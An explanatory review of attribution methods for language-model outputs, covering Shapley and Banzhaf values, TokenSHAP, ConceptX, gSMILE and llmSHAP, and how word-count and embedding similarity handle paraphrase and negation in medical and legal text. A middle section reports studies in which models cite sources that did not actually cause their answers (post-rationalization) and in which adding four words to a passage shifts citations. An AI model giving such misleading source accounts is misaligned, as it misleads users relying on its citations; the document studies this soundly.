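# Tracing generated medical and legal text to its input words: attribution methods and the problem of paraphrase

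## What it means to attribute a generated text to its input words

Input attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by scoring how much each part of the input influenced that output. Researchers developed the best-known of these methods for classifiers, which sort an input into one of a fixed set of categories, such as "fracture" and "no fracture" for an X-ray. They now apply the same methods to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which generate free text. A doctor who asks such a model to summarise a patient's record would want to know which words in the record produced the summary, and a lawyer who asks it whether a contract permits early termination would want to know which words in the contract produced the answer.

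Attribution is harder to apply to generated text than to a classifier's output because the same meaning can be worded in different ways. A classifier's output has clearly changed when it goes from "fracture" to "no fracture", but a language model's output can go from "The capital of France is Paris" to "France's capital is Paris" without changing its meaning. An attribution method for text needs a rule for whether to count this as a change, and the rule affects which input words the output is attributed to.

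### How a language model writes

A language model works with tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, an introductory blog post, uses the example "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which splits into eight tokens ("Krusty" becomes "Kr" and "usty"). From those eight tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which has about 200,000 tokens for GPT-5. In the example, the most likely next token is "No", at about 36%. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so each run adds one token.

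The technical word for such a model is "autoregressive". Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, write the probability of a whole response as the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With $x$ for the input, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ for all the tokens before it:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

The product shrinks fast as the answer gets longer. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about 0.00003. Programs therefore usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

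At any single step, a language model is a classifier whose categories are tokens, so the older attribution methods apply directly to that step. Attributing a whole paragraph is harder because each pair of input and output tokens has its own score. Eight input tokens and a six-token answer produce 48 scores, while a 2,000-token medical record and a 300-token summary would produce 600,000.

A second complication is that the model's own words become part of its input. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of translating "The dog is black" into "Le chien est noir". When the model generates "noir", the preceding French words help to predict it, but "black" accounts for its meaning. On 120 short factual questions, Nguyen found that 29% of the attribution fell on words the model had just generated and 25% on the question, with the rest on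 standing instructions and formatting tokens. Reading those scores as a measure of the question's importance would badly underrate it.

In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out that image classes are mutually exclusive, whereas a sentence usually means the same thing as many other sentences. In one of their examples, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The most likely string has a probability of only 0.5, but the first two strings mean the same thing, so their shared answer has a probability of 0.9. Anyone tracing an output to the words that caused it therefore has to decide first whether "output" means the exact string or what the string asserts.

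### Removing words and sharing the credit

Many attribution methods remove parts of the input to see how the output changes. The unit that receives a score is called a feature, and it can be a token, a word, a phrase, a sentence or one fact from a list. The choice of feature matters because a method that scores whole sentences, as ContextCite mostly does, cannot separate the effect of "no" from that of the rest of "no known allergy to penicillin".

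Removal also has several forms. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the tokens and mention a placeholder as an alternative. The blog post describes a tool that swaps one place name for another, which keeps the sentence readable but means the score compares one place with other places rather than with nothing. Deletion can reverse the meaning of the input. Without "no", "no known allergy to penicillin" becomes "known allergy to penicillin", so the score for "no" compares two opposite statements rather than the presence and absence of a piece of information.

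A coalition is a subset of the features that stays in the input while the others are removed. Three symptoms give eight possible coalitions, from the empty one to the full list. A value function, $v$, turns the model's behaviour on a coalition $S$ into one number, $v(S)$.

The simplest way to score a feature is leave-one-out: remove that feature alone from the full input $X$ and record the change.

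$$\text{score}(i)=v(X)-v(X\setminus\{i\})$$

This takes only one extra run per feature, but it gives misleading scores when the output depends on a combination of features. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, give the smallest possible case, in which two features produce a value of 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model names malaria only if the prompt mentions both a fever and a recent trip to the tropics. Removing either one lowers the value by 1, so the two scores add up to 2, although the difference between the empty prompt and the full one is only 1. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides on game theory, make the same point for a group of any size. If only the complete group produces any value, each member's marginal contribution equals the total, so the members can't all be credited with their full marginal contributions.

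Leave-one-out can also understate influence. Suppose a record states a penicillin allergy twice, and either statement is enough for the model to generate a warning about it. Removing either one leaves the warning unchanged, so both score 0 and the allergy appears to have had no influence on the warning.

The Shapley value deals with both cases by looking at every coalition rather than only the full input. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In attribution the players are features and the winnings are whatever the value function measures:

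$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq X\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|X|-|S|-1)!}{|X|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The square bracket is what feature $i$ adds to coalition $S$. The fraction is a weight, which Jackson and colleagues explain by imagining that the features arrive one at a time in random order. The members of $S$ can arrive before $i$ in $|S|!$ orders, and the remaining features can arrive after it in $(|X|-|S|-1)!$ orders, out of $|X|!$ orders for all the features. The weight is therefore the probability that the features arriving before $i$ are exactly those in $S$. With three features, the weight is 1/3 for joining the empty coalition, 1/6 for joining each of the two single-feature coalitions and 1/3 for joining the pair, and these four weights add up to 1.

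In the malaria case there are two orders. When the fever arrives first it adds 0, and when it arrives second it adds 1:

$$\phi_{\text{fever}}=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=\tfrac12$$

The trip also gets one half, and the total is 1, as it should be. In the allergy case, whichever statement is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each again gets one half. The scores are therefore identical in the two cases, even though the model needed both facts in the first and could have used either one in the second. Leave-one-out has its faults, but it gives different scores in these two cases.

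The appeal of the Shapley value rests on a few axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the value of the full input. Naudot and colleagues measure this from the value of the empty prompt, $v(X)-v(\varnothing)$, because a language model can still respond to an empty string.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition of the others get the same score.
- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition scores 0.

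Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies these axioms together with additivity, which requires the scores for the sum of two value functions to equal the sums of the separate scores. Leave-one-out satisfies symmetry and null player but fails efficiency, as the malaria case shows. The efficiency guarantee also assumes that each coalition has one fixed value, which may not hold when a model picks its words partly at random.

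The Shapley axioms do not restrict the choice of value function $v$. If $v$ measures a change of style, the Shapley value will divide the credit for that change among the input words and still satisfy every axiom.

Testing every coalition is impractical for longer inputs. Ten features make 1,024 coalitions and twenty make more than a million, so methods for longer inputs estimate the scores from a sample. According to the blog post, this takes at least a couple of hundred calls to the model. ContextCite reduces the number of calls by fitting a simple equation. It deletes random sets of sentences and records how probable the original response remains each time. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts this probability (on a stretched scale) from which sentences were present, and uses the weights as the scores. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences. This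 works because usually only a handful of sentences matter to a given statement, and the fitting procedure pushes the weights of the others towards zero.

### Two ways to get a number from a text

All of this assumes that we already have a value function. There are two main ways to build one for a text, and both start from the reference answer, which is the text the model produced from the full input.

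Re-scoring gives the model a reduced input and computes how probable the exact wording of the reference answer still is, without generating a new answer. ContextCite works this way. The method needs access to token probabilities, which companies often withhold. According to the blog post, GPT-5 and Claude provide none, and GPT-4 and Gemini provide them only for the few most likely tokens.

Regeneration has the model write a new answer to the reduced input and then compares that answer with the reference answer. It works on any model that returns text, including closed models, but someone has to decide how similar the two answers are.

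Regeneration needs a value function with paraphrase tolerance, which means it gives a reworded answer a nearly full score if the meaning is the same. Without this tolerance, a change from "Paris" to "It's Paris" would count as a new answer, and any input word whose removal slightly changed the phrasing would look important. Re-scoring produces no second text to compare, so it needs no measure of similarity.

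Re-scoring can have the same problem. Suppose that removing one word shifts the model in the Paris example from 0.5 on "Paris" and 0.4 on "It's Paris" to 0.1 and 0.8. The combined probability of the two answers is still 0.9, but the probability of the reference answer "Paris" has dropped to a fifth of what it was, so re-scoring assigns the missing word a large influence. That score is accurate for the string but misleading about the meaning. Regeneration has the opposite weakness. If the model always writes its most likely answer, and removing a word cuts that answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the text stays the same and the word scores zero. Nguyen holds that the two procedures measure different things, which seems right, so a disagreement between them need not mean that either is wrong.

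Users can also paraphrase the input. One doctor types "shortness of breath" and another types "dyspnoea". Paraphrase tolerance in the value function doesn't help, because the features themselves differ, with three words in one prompt corresponding to one word in the other. The attribution should still credit the same fact in both prompts.

### Measuring likeness of meaning

Most comparisons of answers rely on one of two tools. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred, that a neural network computes from a text in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) made embeddings practical for whole sentences by adapting BERT, an earlier language network. It cut the search for the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences from 65 hours to about five seconds. The usual way to compare two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle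 between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. When it is used to measure how alike two texts are, it is called embedding similarity.

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. A classifier can estimate this by labelling a pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction, and the entailment score is its estimate that one text follows from the other. Entailment may hold in one direction but not the other, as "The patient has bacterial pneumonia" entails "The patient has pneumonia", but not the reverse. Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as equal in meaning only if each entails the other. They attach the question to each answer because "Paris." alone is not a claim. When they checked the classifier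 against 300 hand-labelled answers, it was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

Two-way entailment is still a stricter test than most people's idea of a paraphrase. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) reports on sentence pairs that human annotators labelled for both paraphrase and entailment. Of the pairs they accepted as paraphrases, 64% entailed each other, 28% had entailment in one direction only, and 8% had none in either direction. A scorer that requires entailment in both directions would have marked down more than a third of those paraphrases.

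Embedding similarity tends to give high scores even to texts whose facts differ. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) took 1,000 correct answers and altered only the key fact in each, as if "Paris" had become "Madrid". The average cosine between the original and the false version was 0.91. Entailment classifiers erred in the other direction, giving an average score of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length. These figures are not error rates for clinical or legal text, because each test was designed to expose a particular weakness and the answers come from general-knowledge questions, but they are a good reason to check how both methods perform on such text.

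Checking matters most in medicine and law, where a single word often decides what someone does next. "Known allergy to penicillin" and "No known allergy to penicillin" differ by one word, and a doctor who acts on the wrong one may give a patient a dangerous drug. A lease may let the landlord end it if the tenant misses a payment and ignores a written notice. If "or" replaces "and", one missed payment is enough. These are meaning-changing edits, small changes of wording that alter what a text asserts, permits or requires. If a value function rates such a pair at 0.91, it records a loss of 0.09 for a complete reversal of meaning, and the input word responsible may score no higher than a word that changed only the style.

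### Influence, support and faithfulness

Attribution scores measure an input's influence on the model, not whether the input supports what the model wrote, though the two are often confused. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call attribution "contributive" when it identifies the sources that caused a statement and "corroborative" when it identifies the sources that support it. These can differ when a model misreads its input. For example, a record might mention that the patient's father had diabetes, and the summary might say that the patient has it. Nothing in the record supports that statement, so a search for support may find nothing. A search for influence should find the line about the father, which a doctor would want to see.

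A document can also support a statement without having influenced it. A model may have learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, state this from memory, and then cite a document that happens to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They consider a citation faithful only if the model received the document, the document supports the statement, and it had a causal effect on the statement. In their experiments, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. They identify legal retrieval and medical question answering as areas where misplaced trust is especially harmful, because the documents are complex and support is hard to check by eye.

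*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) tested whether adding a few words to a passage could change which passage a model cites. The model answered questions from five passages and cited one passage per sentence. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, it correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", onto the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The answer stayed the same, but the model now cited the cartoon summary, even though the Ledger article was still available. Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the passage with the added words for between 9% and 15% of claims. On a fourth set, drawn from other web pages, it moved for 3%. These percentages measure how often matching words can move a citation,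 not how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. Still, a citation that moves when four words are added elsewhere was probably not good evidence of where the answer came from.

Attribution scores are faithful to the extent that they reflect what influenced the model, rather than what looks reasonable. Scores that highlight "fever" and "cough" in a pneumonia case will satisfy most doctors, even if the model relied on the patient's age. The standard check is to remove the features with the highest scores and measure how much the output changes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure how much the log-probability of the original response falls, and a larger fall means the method has found more influential sources.

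Nguyen adds that a faithfulness test must measure the same quantity as the scores it is testing. If the scores come from re-scoring, a test by regeneration measures something else. The condition is sensible, but for text it means that the test can miss the same changes in meaning as the scores. Suppose removing the word "no" from a record reverses the answer but barely lowers embedding similarity. The word will get a low score, and a faithfulness test that uses the same embedding similarity will support that score.

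## Removing words and comparing answers: TokenSHAP and ConceptX

TokenSHAP, published in 2024, deletes different sets of words from a prompt, has the model answer each shortened version, and measures how far each new answer has moved from the reference answer. It compares answers by counting shared words, so it can score a paraphrase as a large change even when the meaning is the same. ConceptX, published in 2025, keeps most of this procedure but compares answers by embedding similarity.

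### How TokenSHAP computes a score

Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, split the prompt into tokens or longer pieces and treat each piece as a feature. For the prompt "Can ibuprofen raise blood pressure?", split into five words, the procedure would go like this:

1. The model answers the full prompt, which gives the reference answer.
2. The program builds five shortened prompts that each lack one word, such as "Can raise blood pressure?"
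3. It adds a random sample of other coalitions, such as "ibuprofen pressure". A setting called the sampling ratio controls how many. Five words have 31 non-empty coalitions, so a ratio of 0.5 gives 15 prompts, made up of the five from step 2 and ten others.
4. The model answers every shortened prompt, and the program computes the similarity of each answer to the reference answer.
5. For each word, the program takes the average similarity for the prompts that contain the word and subtracts the average for the prompts that lack it.

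$$\text{score}(i)=\operatorname*{mean}_{S\ni i} v(S)-\operatorname*{mean}_{S\not\ni i} v(S)$$

If the answers average 0.7 when "ibuprofen" is present and 0.2 when it is absent, the word scores 0.5. A last step rescales the scores so that users can compare them across prompts.

The algorithm as printed contains what is probably a slip. It caps the total number of shortened prompts at $n$, the number of words, and the $n$ prompts with one word missing already fill that quota. No random coalition would ever enter the sample. The text of the paper clearly describes random samples, so Horovicz and Goldshmidt presumably meant something else, but the literal version is worth working out because a sampling ratio near zero has the same effect. Write $\ell_i$ for the leave-one-out score of word $i$ and $\bar\ell$ for the average of those scores. The subtraction in step 5 then reduces to

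$$\text{score}(i)=\frac{n}{n-1}\,(\ell_i-\bar\ell)$$

This ranks the words exactly as leave-one-out does. At its cheapest setting, TokenSHAP therefore misses the influence of repeated facts, just as leave-one-out does.

### The subtraction estimates a Banzhaf value

At the other extreme, suppose the program tests every coalition, or draws coalitions so that each is equally likely. Every coalition that contains word $i$ then has a partner that differs only in lacking $i$. Subtracting one average from the other is the same as averaging what $i$ adds across all these pairs:

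$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq X\setminus\{i\}}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

This is the Banzhaf value, which the lawyer John Banzhaf devised in the 1960s to measure voting power. It gives every coalition the same weight. With three features, the other two can form four coalitions, including the empty one, and each gets a weight of 1/4 instead of the 1/3 or 1/6 it gets in the Shapley value.

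Estimating Shapley values requires a different sampling method. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023) describes the usual one, which is to shuffle the features and take those that come before $i$. *NeuroGame Transformer* (2026) estimates both Shapley and Banzhaf values for the tokens of a text, using shuffled orders for Shapley and a coin toss for each token for Banzhaf. TokenSHAP's subtraction corresponds to the Banzhaf procedure. Horovicz and Goldshmidt nevertheless call the result a Shapley value, and later descriptions such as *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) repeat the label.

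As a result, the scores no longer have to add up to the total. Suppose a model names a disease only when the prompt mentions a fever, a rash and a recent tick bite. Each fact has a Shapley value of 1/3, for a total of 1. Each has a Banzhaf value of only 1/4, because adding it changes the answer for just one of the four possible subsets of the other two, so the total is 3/4. TokenSHAP's final rescaling can force the scores to add up to a fixed total, but it does not turn them into Shapley values. A score of 0.25 therefore does not necessarily represent a quarter of the influence on the answer.

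The two formulas can also rank the features differently, but only when there are four or more.

The weights also determine which prompts matter most. In a ten-word prompt, the Shapley value puts a tenth of its weight on the case where all nine other words are present. The Banzhaf value puts only 0.2% there, and almost half on cases where four or five of the other nine are present. In a twenty-word prompt, 88% of all coalitions keep between seven and thirteen words. Most of the evidence therefore comes from prompts with about half their words missing, which are often barely readable. The scores reflect how the model responds to fragments such as "Can raise blood" as well as how it uses a word in a normal sentence.

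The Banzhaf value may still suit language models rather well, and it is a common way to score features in its own right, as *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) points out. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) studied noisy value functions where the features were training images and the value was the accuracy of a model trained on them. When they retrained the model five times with different random seeds, the image rankings by leave-one-out and by Shapley value were almost uncorrelated between runs (average rank correlations of about 0.001 and 0.038). They also proved that, of all the formulas that satisfy every Shapley axiom except possibly efficiency, the Banzhaf value tolerates the most noise in the worst case before two clearly different features swap places. Their experiments are weak evidence about prompts, but the proof concerns the formula itself, so it should also apply to a value function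 that is noisy because a language model words its answers partly at random.

Like TokenSHAP, Wang and Jia use every sampled coalition to score every feature. They do this to estimate Banzhaf values, and they show that no other value in this family has an efficient estimator of that kind. TokenSHAP's shortcut is therefore a reasonable way to estimate Banzhaf values but not Shapley values, and it lacks the Shapley efficiency guarantee. Naudot and colleagues also object that TokenSHAP's random sampling is unstable and that its paper does not analyse how this affects the Shapley axioms.

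### Why word counts tolerate paraphrase poorly

The similarity in step 4 is a cosine between TF-IDF vectors. TF-IDF stands for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", and it is an old technique from search engines. It turns a text into a list with one number for each word in the vocabulary. In a common version, the number for word $w$ in text $d$ is

$$\text{tf-idf}(w,d)=\text{count}(w,d)\times\log\frac{M}{M_w}$$

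where $M$ is the number of texts in some collection and $M_w$ is the number of those texts that contain $w$. A word that appears in nearly every text, such as "the", gets a weight near zero, while a rare word such as "infarction" gets a high one. Horovicz and Goldshmidt do not specify which collection supplies the counts. If it is the set of answers to the shortened prompts, the similarity of two answers depends partly on what the other answers happened to contain.

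Two texts are similar by this measure only if they share words, and synonyms count for nothing. Take "The patient had a heart attack" as the reference answer and start with plain word counts. The sentence has six different words, and so does "The patient suffered a myocardial infarction", which means the same thing. They share "the", "patient" and "a":

$$\cos=\frac{3}{\sqrt6\,\sqrt6}=0.50$$

"The patient had no heart attack" shares five of its six words with the reference answer, so its cosine is 5/6, or 0.83, much higher than the paraphrase's, even though it states the opposite finding. Deleting a word from the record would lower the cosine by 0.50 if the deletion made the model switch to the medical term, but by only 0.17 if it reversed the finding. Leave-one-out would therefore give a word whose deletion changed the style three times the score of a word whose deletion changed the diagnosis.

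The frequency weights will usually make this worse because they give common words less weight. Most of the words that the paraphrase shares with the reference answer are common, and so are the words that set the negated sentence apart ("a" and "no"). For example, if "the", "a", "had" and "no" have a weight of 1, "patient" and "suffered" a weight of 2, and the four medical words a weight of 4, the paraphrase scores 0.15 and the opposite finding scores 0.97. The opposite finding scores high because TF-IDF was designed to find documents about the same topic, and "heart attack" and "no heart attack" are about the same topic.

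### What the TokenSHAP experiments measured

Horovicz and Goldshmidt ran two experiments, neither of which tested paraphrase. In the first, they inserted random words at random places in prompts from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions such as "How does the temperature affect the speed of sound?" A good method should give the inserted words lower scores than the original ones. They compared TokenSHAP with random scores and with scores from the language model Llama 3, which they gave a few worked examples and asked to rate the words directly.

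The original words outscored the inserted ones by an average of 0.033 with TokenSHAP, 0.019 with Llama 3's ratings and 0.017 with random scores. Random scores should show a gap of about zero, but here they produced half of TokenSHAP's gap by chance. The paper gives neither the number of prompts nor a significance test, so it is hard to know how much of the remaining 0.016 is also due to chance. Its abstract claims better agreement with human judgments, although neither experiment included any.

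The second experiment varied the sampling ratio and compared the estimates with "true" Shapley values calculated exhaustively. Horovicz and Goldshmidt probably calculated these with their own subtraction, in which case the benchmark was the Banzhaf value. Always including the prompts with one word missing kept the estimates fairly stable at low ratios. Adding a few random coalitions introduced noise with little benefit, and the estimates clearly improved only from a ratio of about 0.4. At that ratio, a ten-word prompt needs 409 calls to the model, which is feasible, but a twenty-word prompt needs 419,430.

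They list better value functions as future work and mention semantic similarity as something to capture.

### ConceptX: fewer features and a choice of target

Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025) introduced ConceptX in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*. It differs from TokenSHAP in its features, how it removes them and its value function. It keeps TokenSHAP's sampling and subtraction of averages, so it also estimates Banzhaf values when coalitions are equally likely, although Amara et al. describe it as inspired by Shapley.

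The features in ConceptX are content words, which Amara and colleagues call concepts. A grammar tool picks out words such as nouns and verbs, and the program looks them up in ConceptNet, a network of over 8 million terms and 21 million links between them. The program ranks the words by how many links they have and usually keeps them all. Function words such as "the", "of" and "is" stay in every prompt and get no score. Skipping function words roughly halves the computing time and keeps a word like "the" from appearing at the top of an explanation.

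ConceptX also excludes some of the words that matter most in a medical record or a contract. In "no known allergy to penicillin", "no" is a function word, so ConceptX never treats it as a feature and cannot assign it any importance. The same goes for "and" and "or" in a lease, and for "must" and "may", which grammar tools usually tag as auxiliary verbs. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that the method may overlook function words that express negation.

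ConceptX can remove a concept from the prompt in three ways: deleting the word, as TokenSHAP does, replacing it with a neutral word chosen by the language model GPT-4o mini, or replacing it with an antonym from ConceptNet. Replacement keeps the sentence grammatical, which avoids some of the problems caused by deleting words. In one of the paper's examples, "Describe", "qualities", "leader" and "team" become "Mention", "aspects", "individual" and "group". But the replacements are not always neutral. Although GPT-4o mini was instructed to avoid synonyms, it replaced "dumb" with "silly", "remain" with "stay" and "happening" with "occurring". Such a swap barely changes the prompt, so the word will get a low score however much it influenced the answer. Many nouns have no antonym, in which case the antonym method inserts a random word.

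The value function is the cosine between the embedding of the new answer and the embedding of a target text $t$:

$$v(S)=\cos\bigl(\text{Emb}(r(S)),\,\text{Emb}(t)\bigr)$$

Here $r(S)$ is the model's answer to coalition $S$. Embeddings place "heart attack" near "myocardial infarction", so this value function tolerates paraphrase better than TF-IDF does. However, it may not distinguish "heart attack" from "no heart attack", since embeddings have measured failures on negation.

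ConceptX can use three kinds of target. If the target is the reference answer, ConceptX explains what the model wrote. The target can also be another text or an aspect, which is a word or short description such as "harmful" or "woman". In both cases, ConceptX finds the input words that pull the answer towards the target. A hospital could in principle set the target to "emergency" to see which symptoms make a model's advice more urgent. However, scores for these two kinds of target don't explain the reference answer, and closeness to a word is a crude measure, because an answer that warns against something harmful may well be close to "harmful" too.

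### What the ConceptX experiments measured

Amara and colleagues tested three small models: Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o mini. They appear to have run TokenSHAP, their main baseline, with sentence embeddings, since they report its results for two embedding models. Their comparisons therefore show the effect of using concepts and replacements, but not how much embeddings improve on TF-IDF.

The faithfulness test used 1,000 Alpaca prompts, drawn with three random seeds. The program kept the highest-scoring words of each prompt, replaced the rest with dots and measured the embedding similarity between the new answer and the original. ConceptX roughly matched TokenSHAP when the program kept less than half of the words and beat it when the program kept more. Both the test and the scores use embedding similarity, so the test misses the same differences between answers that the scores miss.

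The ConceptX paper includes a test with a known answer, which uses 240 prompts such as "You are a woman. Describe an ideal CEO." and checks how high "woman" or "man" ranks. ConceptX put the gender word first or second in more than half of the cases on all three models, compared with fewer than 10% for TokenSHAP. These rates are not directly comparable because ConceptX ranks far fewer words. The CEO prompt has about four content words, and a random order of four would put the gender word in the top two half of the time. TokenSHAP's result is still poor, since a random order of all eight words would do so 25% of the time. Setting the target to "woman" or "man" instead of the reference answer put the gender word first almost twice as often.

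Gender words scored lower with GPT-4o mini, which Amara and colleagues take as a sign that the model is less biased. That may be right, but a low score then counts against the method in one comparison and in favour of the model in another, which leaves some doubt about what a correct result is.

The third test is the most relevant to text whose meaning depends on small words. The models classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and each method identified the word most responsible for the result. The program then deleted that word, and a separate classifier measured how much the sentiment had changed. The table gives the average change in the classifier's probability; larger changes are better.

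| How the word was chosen | Gemma-3-4B | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o mini | LLaMA-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.132 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.135 |
| TokenSHAP | 0.333 | 0.236 | 0.348 | 0.128 |
| ConceptX, deletion | 0.281 | 0.247 | 0.291 | 0.180 |
| ConceptX, neutral words | 0.252 | 0.253 | 0.259 | 0.172 |
| ConceptX, antonyms | 0.297 | 0.232 | 0.246 | 0.174 |
| GPT-4o mini names the word | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.404 | 0.404 |

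TokenSHAP beat every version of ConceptX on two of the four models. Amara and colleagues suggest that these models rely more on words such as "not", "no" and "without", which TokenSHAP can score and ConceptX can't. This explanation fits the design of the two methods, but it remains a hypothesis because they do not report how often a negation was the top word. If it is correct, leaving out function words would harm attribution more in clinical notes, which contain many negated findings, than in film reviews.

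The last row of the table suggests that the test does not really measure faithfulness. GPT-4o mini won on every model by reading the sentence and its sentiment label and naming the word that seemed most responsible. It had no access to three of the four models it was supposed to explain. Because a separate classifier did the scoring, a method can score well by picking words that obviously carry sentiment, whether or not the model used them.

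A final experiment used 1,113 prompts from Salad-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, and removed the word that each method ranked as most responsible for the harm. Mistral-7B gave unsafe answers to 46.3% of the unedited prompts. Removing a random word cut this to 38.3%, removing TokenSHAP's word to 31.2%, and removing ConceptX's word to 24.2%. Removing a word chosen by GPT-4o mini did slightly better, at 23.3%, as did leaving the prompt intact and reminding the model to behave responsibly, at 22.3%. ConceptX clearly finds words that affect the answer, but this is easier when the word is "drug" or "theft" than when it is "not". Removing the subject of a request will also often make it harmless, whatever the model was relying on.

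### gSMILE: a linear model of word distances

Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, instead compare answers by word mover's distance. This metric treats each word as a point in an embedding space and finds the least total movement needed to turn one text's words into the other's. The words in "heart attack" lie near those in "myocardial infarction", so the distance between such paraphrases is small. However, the metric ignores word order, and changing "a" to "no" moves only one word, even though it can reverse the meaning.

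gSMILE alters the prompt many times, records how far each new answer lies from the reference answer, and fits a linear equation that predicts this distance from which words were present. The coefficients are the scores. Altered prompts that stay close to the original count for more, with a weight of $\exp(-(\delta/\sigma)^2)$, where $\delta$ is the word mover's distance between the two prompts and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls. These weights separate gSMILE from TokenSHAP more than the linear equation does. *LS-Tree* (2019) cites a proof that the best linear fit to a value function has the Banzhaf values as its coefficients, and that fit treats all coalitions equally. gSMILE pays more attention to prompts that still resemble what the user typed, which seems sensible for text.

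The evidence for it is thin. Dehghani and colleagues used ten prompts, marked the important words in each by hand, and tested GPT-3.5, LLaMA 3.1 70B and Claude 2.1. The chance that a marked word outscored an unmarked one was 84%, 84% and 88%, respectively. This measures agreement with what people expect, not faithfulness. As their measure of faithfulness, they correlated these results with the models' published accuracy on other tests. They report a correlation of 0.994, but it is based on only three models, and it could not show whether any particular score reflects what influenced an answer.

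They also added one irrelevant token to the end of each prompt and checked whether the same words still came out as important. Of all the words that were important with or without the token, the share that were important in both cases averaged 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for LLaMA 3.1 and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. For LLaMA 3.1 and Claude 2.1, on average, more than half of the words were important in only one of the two cases.

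## Attributing a diagnosis to listed symptoms: llmSHAP

llmSHAP, which Naudot and colleagues published in November 2025, scores the items in a list, such as a patient's symptoms, by how much each one influenced a model's answer. Like ConceptX, it removes items, has the model answer again, and compares the answers by embedding similarity. Naudot and colleagues were mainly interested in what happens to the Shapley axioms when a model answers the same prompt differently each time.

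Naudot and colleagues used a public dataset that pairs diseases with lists of symptoms. They put each list into a prompt asking what disease the patient most likely had, and treated each symptom as a feature. The model was gpt-4.1-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, at a temperature of 0.2. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one. A small network called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 computed the embeddings. The researchers say that their results do not support using language models for diagnosis, which they call a high-risk use, and that the symptoms are only an illustration.

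Removing an item from a list leaves a readable prompt, so llmSHAP avoids the sentence fragments that TokenSHAP produces. But a missing symptom could mean that the patient does not have it or that nobody checked. A doctor who reads a list without "fever" may assume that the patient's temperature is normal, and a model's diagnosis may reflect the same assumption. The score for "fever" then compares a fever partly with a normal temperature and partly with an unmeasured one. The lists also contain only symptoms that the patient has, so the study did not test findings such as "no fever".

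### Four ways to compute the scores

Naudot and colleagues compared four variants, which differ mainly in how many times they call the model.

The plain variant applies the Shapley formula directly. For each symptom, it calls the model twice for every coalition of the other symptoms, once with the symptom and once without. With ten symptoms, the other nine form 512 coalitions, so each symptom needs 1,024 calls and the whole list needs 10,240.

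The cached variant stores the first answer for each coalition and reuses it. Ten symptoms form 1,024 coalitions, so this variant makes 1,024 calls.

The sliding-window variant takes a few neighbouring symptoms at a time (three in the experiment) and computes Shapley values among them while all the other symptoms stay in the prompt. It then moves one place down the list and repeats. Each symptom's final score is its average over the windows that contain it. Ten symptoms have eight such windows with eight coalitions each, which makes 64 calls. Neighbouring windows share some coalitions, so storing the answers would reduce this to 36.

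Leave-one-out needs only 11 calls, one with the full list and one with each of the ten symptoms removed in turn. It is the same as a sliding window of size one.

| Variant | Calls for ten symptoms | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Shapley | 10,240 | On average only | On average only | On average only |
| Cached Shapley | 1,024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window of three | 64 | No | No | Yes |
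| Leave-one-out | 11 | No | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows apply only when each coalition has one fixed value. If the model generates a new answer each time a coalition is evaluated, those two variants also satisfy their remaining axioms only on average.

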